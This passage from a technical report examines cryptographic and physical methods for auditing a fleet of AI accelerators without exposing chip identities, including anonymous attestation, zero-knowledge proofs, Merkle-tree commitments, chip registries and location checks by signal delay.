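Unlinkable proofs don't help if the disclosed facts identify the chip. Suppose four companies packaged the 20,000 accelerators over 50 weeks, each packaging the same number every week. Each combination of company and week would then cover 100 chips. If 1% of the chips have had a memory repair, disclosing the company, the week and the repair would leave one matching chip on average.

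The issuer's name can also help identify a chip. If a small country's inspectorate has approved only 30 accelerators, any proof based on its approval comes from one of those 30.

Before answering, the operator can count how many of its chips match each requested combination and object if the number is too low. It should count across all its audits, because two harmless questions asked in different months can be revealing if the same auditor can link the answers.

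However, an auditor may need some way to link answers, if only to avoid counting a chip twice. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes a version of BBS for checkers that need to recognise a returning holder, and Direct Anonymous Attestation can offer something similar.

### Proofs over signatures that devices already make

The operator could copy a BBS certificate to a machine that has no accelerator. To prevent this, the maker includes the chip's public key among the signed fields, and the auditor requires a new signature from the chip each time. But the operator can't show the public key, because it would identify the chip, and without the key the auditor can't check the signature in the normal way.

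The operator can solve this by proving in zero knowledge that the signature is valid. Lehmann and Zacharakis, in *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones*, do this for ECDSA, a common signature scheme and essentially the only one that the secure hardware in today's phones supports. The auditor sends a nonce, and the device signs it. The device's software then rewrites the signature as a number *z* and a point *K* that satisfy:

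*zK* = *αG* + *Q*

Here *Q* is the hidden public key, and anyone can calculate *α* from the nonce and *K*. If the operator showed both *z* and *K*, the auditor could solve the equation for *Q* and recognise the chip. The operator therefore shows *K*, which is different for every signature, and proves that it knows a *z* that fits the key in its certificate. A version of Schnorr's protocol proves part of this with little computation, and a more general proof system proves the rest.

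Another approach leaves the issuer's ECDSA signature in place too and proves everything about the certificate at once. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* points to work at Google and Microsoft that turns existing certificates into anonymous ones. Google's system, Longfellow, is based on research by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat. The table compares it with the options Lehmann and Zacharakis describe. The company Ubique built a prototype for a European innovation competition.

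| System | What it proves | Time to make a proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow | An ordinary ECDSA certificate and the device's signature | 500 ms on a phone | 300 KB |
| Ubique's prototype | A BBS certificate and the device's ECDSA signature | 700 ms | About 200 KB |
| Lehmann and Zacharakis, simplest mathematics | The device's signature only | 356 ms | 172 KB |
| Lehmann and Zacharakis, established curves | The device's signature only | 2.6 s on a laptop | 3.2 KB |
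| Lehmann and Zacharakis, fastest version | The device's signature only | 344 ms | 1.46 KB |

The last three rows leave out the BBS part, which adds very little. The fastest version relies on a less common elliptic curve, so its users must accept an extra security assumption.

An operator with 20,000 accelerators could use any of these. With Longfellow, a single phone could make one proof for each chip in under three hours, producing 6 gigabytes of data. The fastest version by Lehmann and Zacharakis would produce 29 megabytes, and the auditor could check all the proofs in 18 minutes, at 54 milliseconds each. The operator could also divide the work among its 2,500 servers, each of which would make eight proofs.

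These figures are for identity certificates, and proofs about an accelerator's firmware would be harder. In Lehmann and Zacharakis's scheme, the device signs only a nonce that the checker knows, which saves work. An accelerator signs a report that contains its firmware hashes. To hide those hashes, the operator has to prove that it hashed the secret report correctly, that the signature matches the report, and that the firmware hashes are on the approved list. Nvidia's certificate chain adds more steps. To hide a GPU's identity, the operator would have to prove at least three signatures: those on the report, the attestation key's certificate and the device identity key's certificate. Babel and Sedlmeir argue that general-purpose proofs can handle such chains and private checks for revoked certificates, and their tests on phones and other devices gave speeds they consider practical.

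The proof program would also have to match the chip's signature scheme exactly. Lehmann and Zacharakis work with signatures on the P-256 curve, and *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a certificate format that supports P-256 keys. A chip that signs on a different curve, such as the larger P-384, would need a new proof program and new timing measurements.

Errors in these programs are a more serious concern. Lehmann and Zacharakis note that subtle mistakes have repeatedly caused critical vulnerabilities in deployed systems, and that more than eight years of efforts to standardise general-purpose proofs have not produced agreement. An auditor that keeps ordinary signed evidence can recheck the files after somebody finds a mistake. If a zero-knowledge system is faulty, a forged proof may look just like an honest one, and the auditor has no underlying files to recheck. The auditor could ask the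 operator to keep the original evidence under seal in case the system turns out to be faulty.

The chip's maker could also undermine the operator's privacy. To make an ECDSA signature, the chip generates a random number, which determines the point *K* that the auditor sees. The maker could secretly program the chip to choose this number so that *K* encodes the chip's serial number in a form only the maker can read. The signatures would still be valid, and the operator would have no easy way to notice. Friedrichs and colleagues propose using BLS signatures in the device instead. Each message has exactly one valid BLS signature, so the chip cannot hide a signal by choosing among several. The chip would have to support BLS, so this is an option only for future accelerators.

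### Proving something about secret firmware

All these methods can hide which approved firmware a chip runs, but someone still has to decide which firmware to approve, and a hash alone doesn't help them decide. According to Imamura, Sadeghi and Stüble pointed this out in 2004 and proposed property-based attestation, which attests a program's properties instead of its hash.

Early versions relied on people to inspect the code. In a 2006 protocol by Liqun Chen and colleagues, a trusted certifier examines each configuration and signs a statement that it has the property. The device then proves that it runs a certified configuration without revealing which one. A 2008 protocol replaces the certifier with a published list of acceptable configurations. The proof hides which configuration a device runs only if the list has more than one entry. If an accelerator's list had four firmware builds, for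 example, an attacker who knew of a flaw in one of them couldn't tell from the proof which machines to target.

Neither protocol helps if the maker won't let anyone inspect its firmware. Imamura's "attestable audit" is meant for this case. It has software do the inspection inside protected hardware of the kind used for confidential computing. For an accelerator's firmware, the steps would be:

1. The maker gives its secret source code to a build program in protected hardware. The program produces the firmware, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the firmware.
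2. The maker gives the same source code to an audit program, also in protected hardware. The program runs a set of tests, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the test settings and results.
3. The accelerator attests its firmware in the usual way.
4. The verifier checks that both statements refer to the same source code and build settings, and that the accelerator's measurement matches the one in the build statement.

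The build and audit programs must be public so that the verifier can work out what their measurements should be. Otherwise, the verifier would have to trust whoever supplied the programs instead of trusting the maker.

The tests could include a search for known types of mistake, fuzzing, which feeds the firmware random inputs, or a check of a mathematical proof. A checked proof is stronger evidence than a clean fuzzing result, because it can establish that the firmware always enforces a certain limit, under stated assumptions, while fuzzing shows only that nothing went wrong on the inputs tried.

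Imamura considered using zero-knowledge proofs for the whole task but found them too slow for work as heavy as building and fuzzing software, because they require more computation as the calculation becomes more complex. Protected hardware runs the existing tools with a modest slowdown, but the verifier has to trust that hardware, and physical attacks can extract its signing keys.

His prototype is much smaller than the full design and leaves out the build step and the later matching against a running device. It ran on a rented Microsoft Azure machine with Intel's SGX, a type of protected hardware for ordinary processors. The program took a Python script, checked its syntax, and scanned it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The hardware then signed a statement containing the results and the script's hash. The paper gives no timings. The prototype shows that an existing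 scanner can run inside protected hardware and produce a signed result, but getting an accelerator's firmware through the whole process would be a much larger job.

The design also leaves several problems for a compute auditor to solve:

- **The exact build is still visible.** The verifier sees the firmware's measurement, so it can tell which machines run the same version, even though it can't see the code. The operator would need an intermediary or a zero-knowledge proof to hide this.
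- **The maker can choose which results to show.** It could run 50 audits and present the three that went well. Imamura recommends that the checker specify the tests and settings it requires, just as it should specify the fields of a certificate.
- **Short secrets are open to guessing.** The statements contain plain hashes of the hidden files. A large body of source code is safe, but a settings file with only 1,000 plausible versions would be as easy to guess as an unsalted serial number.
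- **Statements can expire.** If the protected hardware turns out to have a flaw, the maker may have to repeat the build. Unless the new firmware is identical to the old, the operator then has to install it on every affected accelerator.

Imamura suggests that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the protected hardware so that nobody with a reason to cheat can physically reach it. That works for many kinds of software, but in a compute audit the cloud company may be the operator under audit or a large customer of the maker.

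The technique could be useful beyond firmware, because the secret input can be any file. An operator might submit its confidential network configuration and have a public program confirm that no more than 1,000 accelerators share a fast network. The auditor would still need evidence that the switches were using that configuration. A public program running inside protected hardware could also replace the trusted intermediary. It would read the evidence from all 20,000 accelerators and release only the overall result. The prototype included neither use.

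### What has run on accelerators

Signed attestation results are the only item in the table that accelerators already support in commercial use. The other methods were demonstrated on different hardware.

| Method | Where it has run | What it would still need for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Nvidia GPUs, through Nvidia's and Intel's verification services | A body both sides accept, and a result without identifiers |
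| Salted hashes | A finished standard, aimed mainly at identity data | Makers or verifiers willing to issue such certificates |
| BBS tied to a device key | Phones and laptops | New certificates from makers, and a match with the chip's signature scheme |
| Zero-knowledge proofs over ECDSA | Phones and laptops | Proof programs for accelerator reports and certificate chains |
| Attestable audit | An ordinary Intel processor, with a Python script | The maker's source code, and a build program that reproduces the chip's measurements |

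*Achieving Higher Level of Assurance in Privacy Preserving Identity Wallets* presents DOOR, a system that combines selective disclosure with a TPM. Each certified fact acts as a separate key tied to the TPM, and the holder can withhold any of these facts. An operator could try this on its existing servers, but the disclosed facts would be about the TPM, not the eight accelerators in the same server.

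Salted hashes would take the least work to introduce. The maker already has the public key and production records of every chip it has sold, so it could issue SD-JWT certificates for the operator's 20,000 accelerators without changing the hardware. The operator could then choose which fields each auditor sees, though any auditor that had seen a chip's certificate before would still recognise the chip.

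## Counting a fleet without handing over serial numbers

With fully anonymous proofs, an auditor could count the same chip twice. An operator that had secretly sold 2,000 of its 20,000 accelerators could submit second proofs from 2,000 of the remaining chips, and the auditor would still count 20,000.

Understating the size of a fleet, perhaps to stay below a cap, is easier than overstating it, because the operator can just leave some accelerators out of the audit. Cryptography can expose an accelerator that answers twice, but not one that was left out.

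### Direct Anonymous Attestation

The designers of the TPM faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. A TPM had to prove that it was genuine without letting anyone track its owner. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the simpler solutions and their faults. If each TPM signs with its own permanent key, anyone can link everything it does. If every TPM has the same key, nobody can tell them apart, but anyone who extracts and publishes that key makes fakes indistinguishable from real TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's first solution was an intermediary that knew every TPM's permanent key and certified a new key for each use. The intermediary had to be online for every transaction, and if it shared its records with the checker, the checker could identify every TPM.

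*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) presents a scheme that removes the need for the intermediary, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it. The scheme, known as DAA, has two stages when applied to an accelerator.

The accelerator joins once, by generating a secret number *f* and sending the maker a value that hides *f*, along with proof that the accelerator is genuine. The maker signs the hidden number without learning it, and the accelerator keeps the signature as its membership certificate.

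After that, the accelerator can sign as often as it likes. Each time, it proves in zero knowledge that it knows a secret for which it has a membership certificate, without showing the secret or the certificate. It also reveals a pseudonym:

*N* = *ζ*<sup>*f*</sup>

Both sides derive the base *ζ* by hashing the auditor's name. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes it infeasible to work back from *N* to *f*. The proof also covers the pseudonym, so the accelerator can't make one up.

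The table shows two accelerators with toy numbers and the prime 23. For example, 2<sup>6</sup> is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.

| | Secret *f* | Pseudonym for auditor A (base 2) | Pseudonym for auditor B (base 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 1 | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Accelerator 2 | 7 | 13 | 2 |

Auditor A sees 18 every time accelerator 1 answers, so it notices repeats. If A and B compare lists, they could work out by trial whether A's 18 belongs with B's 16 or B's 2, but only because these numbers are so small. With numbers of realistic size, they would have to break the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, on which much of modern cryptography relies.

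### Flaws and repairs

Smyth, Ryan and Chen showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that corrupt administrators could use a weakness in the original scheme to violate privacy. In a compute audit, a maker and an auditor might work together to do this. A chip also gives the maker a pseudonym when it joins, so if the maker and the auditor used the same base, they could match their lists of pseudonyms. The operator should therefore check how each side derives its base.

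Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues found in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that an insecure protocol could pass the mathematical models researchers used to check such schemes. The version in TPM 2.0 had flaws of its own, according to Camenisch, Chen and colleagues in *One TPM to Bind Them All*. The host computer could use the TPM's commands to obtain information about the TPM's secret. This could cut the strength of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85, reducing an attacker's work by a factor of about 9 trillion. Someone who later took over the host could also identify the signatures it had already made. An earlier repair would have let a doctored TPM hide a signal in its signatures.

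Camenisch and colleagues proposed a repair that needs only small changes to the TPM's commands, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted part of it. An auditor who wants DAA on accelerators should specify exactly which repaired version to use.

Privacy also depends on the host, the computer around the TPM. A TPM is a small chip, so DAA leaves much of the work to the host, and Camenisch notes that a corrupt host can always add an identifier to the messages. In an audit the host belongs to the operator, which has no reason to add one. However, the host may also run the maker's drivers and monitoring software, which could add one.

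### Excluding a compromised chip

A thief who extracts *f* from an accelerator can write a program that impersonates the accelerator. Revoking the accelerator's certificate in the usual way doesn't work, because the accelerator never shows the certificate. DAA also lacks the master key that some similar schemes use to identify a signer.

Camenisch describes two checks that still work. If the stolen secret becomes public, the auditor calculates the pseudonym it would produce and rejects any answer that matches. If the secret isn't public, the auditor can look for a pseudonym that appears too often. The second check is especially useful in a count, where each accelerator should answer once. A hundred copies of one stolen secret produce the same pseudonym, so together they add only one to the total. A single copy used in place of a sold accelerator would still pass, unless an inspector checks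 the hardware.

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a related scheme that Intel built into its processors, also lets an auditor exclude a chip whose secret nobody else knows. Camenisch and colleagues explain that each signature contains a random base *B* and the value *B*<sup>*f*</sup>, where *f* is the chip's secret. To exclude the signer, the auditor puts this pair on a list. Every chip must then prove in zero knowledge that its own secret didn't produce any pair on the list. If an inspector found that somebody had tampered with an accelerator, the auditor could exclude it from later audits without learning its serial number. But each chip needs a separate proof for every entry, so with 500 entries, 20,000 accelerators would have to make 10 million proofs for each audit.

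EPID also shows that anonymous attestation can lose customers to other methods. Intel gave each processor a unique signing key belonging to a group, and ran the online service that checked the signatures. It dropped EPID from its main server processors, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable. Intel said data-centre customers had moved to attestation with ordinary ECDSA signatures, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025, and its newer products support only the ECDSA method.

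Those customers were probably checking machines they already knew, so anonymity was of little use to them. It is more useful to an operator that has to answer to an outsider. Even so, an anonymous scheme for accelerators would be easier to sell if organizations other than the manufacturer could run the verifier.

### The count, step by step

DAA has run in millions of chips, but they are security chips, not accelerators. An auditor might use it to count the TPMs in the operator's 2,500 servers. The following count of the accelerators themselves is a design assembled from known parts, not a system in use:

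1. The maker lets each accelerator join once and gives it one membership certificate, which also covers its speed.
2. The auditor announces a nonce and a base, which it derives by hashing a phrase such as "Inspectorate A, fleet count, March 2027".
3. Within an hour, each accelerator signs the nonce and sends its pseudonym, with proofs that its speed and firmware meet the rule.
4. The auditor sorts the pseudonyms, discards repeats, and counts the rest.
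5. The operator signs the total, together with a commitment to a hidden list of where each accelerator is.

The auditor ends up with 20,000 numbers that mean nothing to anyone else, and a total that the operator can't later deny.

The count is accurate only if the maker lets each accelerator join just once in step 1. An accelerator that joined twice with two secrets would have two pseudonyms and count as two. The maker therefore has to keep a list of the permanent keys of accelerators that have joined and refuse a second request from any of them.

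The auditor, not the operator, must set the base. DAA lets a chip pick a random base for each signature. This is ideal for privacy, but the chip would have a new pseudonym with every answer. The base can be reused or changed between audits. If the auditor used the same one every year, it could see, for example, that 300 accelerators had left the fleet and 500 had joined. Including the date in the base hides this turnover, because every pseudonym changes with the date.

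Unlinkability between auditors also makes double counting possible. If two countries' inspectorates count on different days with different bases, an operator could fly accelerators from one country to the other and have both count them. The inspectorates can prevent this by using the same base for a joint count, but they could then recognise each other's pseudonyms from that count.

Some rules require a sum instead of a count, such as the total TPP that serves customers from restricted countries. Additive homomorphic encryption can hide the individual figures. Anyone can combine an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 8 without decrypting them. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this to collect performance statistics from GPUs. One server adds up the encrypted figures and sends only the encrypted totals to the chip's designer, who holds the key. In the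 paper's simulation, one server costing about $6,000 a year could handle 100,000 GPUs.

The operator's servers could report customer use in the same way, and the auditor would decrypt only the total. But the design assumes that the party adding the figures doesn't collude with the party holding the key, and the auditor would need separate evidence that the figures are true, since the design doesn't check them.

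### Committing to a list and opening it later

The auditor now has 20,000 pseudonyms but doesn't know whether each one corresponds to a real accelerator. Inspectors need to visit some of the accelerators, and the operator must not be able to change its list of locations after learning which ones they picked. A Merkle tree can commit the operator to the whole list in advance while keeping it secret.

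For each pseudonym, the operator writes an entry containing the site, rack, slot and a random salt. It sorts the entries by pseudonym, so that entry 7,311 belongs to the 7,311th pseudonym on the auditor's list. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. The operator signs the root and gives it to the auditor.

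To open entry 4 in a tree of four, the operator shows that entry, the hash of entry 3, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with the hash of entry 3, combines that with the joint hash, and checks that the final result matches the root. The auditor learns nothing about the other three entries. A tree for 20,000 accelerators has 15 levels, so the operator must provide 15 hashes to open an entry, or 480 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

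*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes such a tree for declarations of nuclear sites, and several of its details would be useful here. An entry can contain the hash of a second, more detailed message, so the operator could reveal the building when the inspectors book their travel, and the rack and slot when they arrive. Each entry can also include a random number from the auditor, which proves that the operator wrote the entry after receiving that number. And if each month's signed root covers a hash of the previous month's, the operator can't quietly replace January's list in June.

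Neither the auditor nor the operator should choose the entries alone. UNIDIR (2025) suggests using publicly available random number generators to select missile silos for a state to show, and the two sides could select accelerators the same way.

At the rack, the inspector disconnects the server from the network and challenges the accelerator directly, using the same base as in the count. If the pseudonym matches the entry, the accelerator is the one listed for that location. The operator can keep the serial number covered during this check.

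### How many accelerators to inspect

Inspecting all 20,000 accelerators would take a long time, but a random sample can reveal widespread cheating. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false (*f* no longer stands for a chip's secret) and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The arithmetic is the same as for the second laboratory's repeat tests. If 1% are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula assumes that inspectors might draw the same accelerator twice, so they need fewer checks if they cross off each one they have checked.

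| False entries among 20,000 | Checks for a 95% chance, repeats allowed | Checks for a 95% chance, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 299 | 296 |
| 20 (0.1%) | 2,995 | about 2,780 |
| 1 (0.005%) | 59,914 | 19,000 |

A small sample is enough to detect a large fraud but is very unlikely to find a single missing chip. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet if the fraction of missing chips stays the same, so 299 checks would also be enough for 200,000 accelerators.

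The auditor should calculate the fraction from the rule. To hide 12 million TPP, the limit in the November 2026 export rule, the operator would have to misdeclare about 758 H100s, or 3.8% of the fleet. Detecting that would take 78 checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a proposed agreement that would monitor computing capacity from as little as 16 H100s. If only 16 of the 20,000 entries were false, the auditor would need about 3,400 checks.

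These figures hold only if every entry is equally likely to be sampled. If the inspectors visit only one of the operator's two sites and all the false entries are at the other, they will find none, however many they check. Repeating the audit greatly reduces the chance of missing false entries. If 200 entries stay false all year, the chance that four separate samples of 299 all miss them is about 1 in 160,000.

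A mismatch can also result from a routine replacement. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 accelerators a year, the operator would replace about 38 in the two weeks between a count and an inspection. Inspectors checking 299 entries would find at least one of these in somewhat under half of all audits. They should ask for the repair record before suspecting fraud.

### Accelerators that never answer

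The inspectors draw their sample from the operator's own list, so if an operator owned 22,000 accelerators and listed 20,000, they would never come across the other 2,000. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) similarly distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centres and chips as a separate task from checking the known ones.

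Inspectors could search for the missing 2,000 accelerators from outside, but there may be little to see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, unless someone is hiding them. The largest clue is the cooling equipment. Image-recognition software that they cite missed all four data centres below that size in its sample. The 2,000 accelerators would draw only about 2 megawatts, and 100 of them would fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual equipment outside.

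Production records are a better place to start, because the operator doesn't control them. The maker knows how many chips it has certified and shipped. For each model, an auditor could try to balance the books:

chips made = chips counted + unsold stock + chips in transit + scrapped chips + chips unaccounted for

Public figures fall far short of this. Koopmanschap and Barten use *AI Chip Owners*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The data set covers accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

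| Epoch AI's figures, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them | Chips | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All chips | 20.2 million | 100% |

Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house only about 15% of these chips, or 3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

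This limit is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI "traced" chips mostly by starting from the makers' revenue and dividing the chips among owners using company statements and analysts' estimates, without following individual chips. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes a lot about its capacity, the 90% range for GPUs added in 2025 runs from 237,000 to 258,000. That range is 21,000 wide, which is more than the operator's whole fleet. A company could also hide some of the chips it is known to own. If it had a million, hiding 20,000 would barely affect the estimate.

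Smuggling makes chips harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia computing power reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. H100-equivalents measure speed, so the number of chips may differ. Most of this computing power appears to have gone through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI also mentions an allegation that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. An anonymous count could test such an allegation, because the auditor would only have to compare the number of pseudonyms with the number of chips on the invoices.

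### A registry of chips

A registry would replace these estimates with records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking. They think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory.

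Each new accelerator would get a registry entry when it is packaged, and the owner would report every sale, export and disposal. Suppose the registry's keeper signs a statement that the operator has 22,000 accelerators, and the auditor has counted 20,000 pseudonyms. The operator then has to produce the other 2,000 or account for them with sales records or scrap receipts. The auditor can compare the totals without knowing which pseudonym belongs to which serial number.

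The totals could match even if the operator put 2,000 of its own accelerators to undeclared use, because it could borrow 2,000 from another company for the count. If the auditor counts both companies in the same hour with the same base, the borrowed accelerators will either appear twice or be missing from the lender's total. Alternatively, the registry's keeper could put the operator's registered keys into a Merkle tree and sign the root. Each accelerator would then prove in zero knowledge that its key is in the tree.

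Older chips remain a problem because the registry would have to start with whatever their owners declared, and the maker's sales records would list only the first buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for existing chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limits get lower.

### What a registry gives away

A full registry would contain much of what the operator is trying to hide. Philippe and colleagues designed their tree because a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites would also have been a list of targets. A list of serial numbers, owners and addresses would similarly help anyone planning to steal from, hack or bomb AI data centres.

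Totals alone can be sensitive. Competitors and investors now rely on uncertain estimates like Epoch AI's. If the registry showed that the operator's total rose by 8,000 chips in May, they would learn the size and timing of a delivery that the operator might not have announced.

Splitting up the records would limit the damage from a leak. The maker could keep the serial numbers and first buyers, which it already knows. The regulator could keep each owner's total, and the operator could keep the locations in its own Merkle tree. An intruder would have to break into all three to reconstruct the full list. A government with legal power over all three could still demand the full list.

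An auditor could also use the registry to check one chip without seeing the others. The design by Philippe and colleagues gives each of the 151,200 points on a map grid of North Korea its own entry in the tree, and most entries record that nothing is there. If the United States suspected a site, North Korea could open that one entry and prove whether it had declared the site. A chip registry could reserve an entry for every accelerator ever made. A tree with 25 levels has room for 33.5 million entries, more than Epoch AI's total, and would take up about 2 gigabytes.

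If customs officers then found an accelerator in a warehouse, the registry's keeper could open that chip's entry and prove whether anyone had declared it. An empty entry would give the auditor a reason to trace the rest of the shipment.

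## Judging how far to trust the chip and its maker

The anonymous count, the committed list of locations and the registry all depend on the accelerator's signature. A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular private key. To conclude that the operator has a genuine accelerator running approved firmware, the auditor must also make the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | What the auditor can still check |
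|---|---|---|
| Only the chip has its private key | A program with a copy can answer for a chip that is elsewhere, and can sign any firmware hash | Whether the key still works when the chip is disconnected; the chip itself |
| The answer comes from the chip under audit | A genuine chip in another building passes for the one in the rack | The chip at the rack, with the network disconnected; the delay of its reply |
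| The firmware does what its reviewers believe | The hash is right, but the settings reported may be wrong | Power use and network traffic, measured from outside |
| The maker's signing keys and reference values are honest | Invented chips and altered firmware pass every test | The hardware, by inspection and laboratory tests; production records |

### When an assumption fails

Each copied device key compromises the audit of only one accelerator. An anonymous count, for example, counts duplicate keys only once, so an operator would need 2,000 different keys to hide 2,000 missing accelerators.

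Since 2025, researchers have found physical weaknesses in protected hardware from several makers. Nvidia says in an August 2025 white paper, cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), that confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Ansari finds that the industry generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a cloud company's guarded building, but in a compute audit the party with a motive to attack the chips has them in its own building for years.

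Firmware flaws are easier to recover from, because the maker can release an update and the auditor can stop accepting the old version. How much an update repairs depends on which key the flaw exposed. An Nvidia GPU's attestation key changes with certain firmware updates, so the auditor can reject the old key. Its device identity key never changes, so if that key leaks, the chip must be replaced. The operator must also be unable to reinstall the flawed version. Scher and Thiergart note that H100s appear to have protection against this, but doubt that it is secure enough.

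Theft of the maker's signing key would be much worse. The thief could certify any number of accelerators that don't exist, and if the maker withdrew the key, all the genuine chips' certificates signed with it would also become invalid. An independent body could limit the damage by keeping a dated list of hashes of all the certificates the maker has issued. The auditor could then still accept certificates that were on the list before the theft.

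### Asking for the chip itself

When signatures are in doubt, the auditor has to examine the hardware, and labels are less reliable than a key. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), inspectors were shown non-working replicas of servers that had already been shipped to China. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first check and then challenging a powered-on chip to confirm its identity.

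They also propose random return requests, in which the regulator selects chips and the operator has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country already. In their proposal, the regulator chooses by serial number, but an auditor who wants to protect the operator's privacy could instead choose entries from the anonymous count and challenge each chip on arrival.

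Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to the work data centres already do. At one US supercomputing centre, staff physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year, less than a tenth of the 5% assumed earlier for the operator. At that rate, the operator would replace 90 of its 20,000 accelerators a year. The 299 returns needed for a 95% chance of finding a fraud involving 1% of the fleet would more than quadruple the number of accelerators its staff handle. A few returns a year would add little work, but they would detect only very large frauds.

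### Locating a chip by signal delay

Returns and inspections show where a chip is on one day. Signal delay can provide evidence every hour. The idea, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* worked out in 2024, relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

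greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 20 milliseconds and the auditor didn't subtract it, the limit would grow by 2,000 kilometres. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the operator might use a radio link, a cautious auditor would set the limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 kilometres.

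Each landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that this evidence can show only that a chip is near a landmark, not that it is far away, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster. If a landmark near the operator's site gets a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is within 150 kilometres of it, and if the border is 500 kilometres away, the chip is in the country. A reply after 30 milliseconds wouldn't show that the chip had left, since the network might be busy.

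Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs. Most of their landmarks belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices.

| GPU or test | Landmarks used | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Weaker test, site in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

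In the weaker test, Reykjavik fitted the measurements as well as Sofia did. The B200 result was so precise mainly because one landmark was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay had to discard a 169th landmark because its reported time was physically impossible from its registered position. The register was probably wrong, but anyone who controlled a landmark could falsify its times.

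The timed replies in the B200 test came from an open port on the server, not from the GPU. The 44-kilometre figure is therefore a good measure of how precisely an auditor can locate a cooperative operator's server, but it doesn't prove that the GPU was in that server.

### Why timing needs a trustworthy identity

Suppose the operator moves an accelerator 3,000 kilometres away. If the operator has copied the accelerator's key to a computer at the old site, the landmark gets valid replies as quickly as before, so timing can't reveal the move. Without a copy, the operator must forward every challenge to the accelerator and send the reply back, which adds at least 30 milliseconds over fibre, a delay the landmark can detect.

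The more the timing of honest replies varies, the less forwarding the auditor can detect. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate that each millisecond of tolerance lets an operator hide about 100 kilometres of fibre. In their simulation, an ordinary 5G mobile connection required a tolerance of 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide about 3,900 kilometres. A 5G service designed for short, steady delays reduced the tolerance to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide about 260 kilometres.

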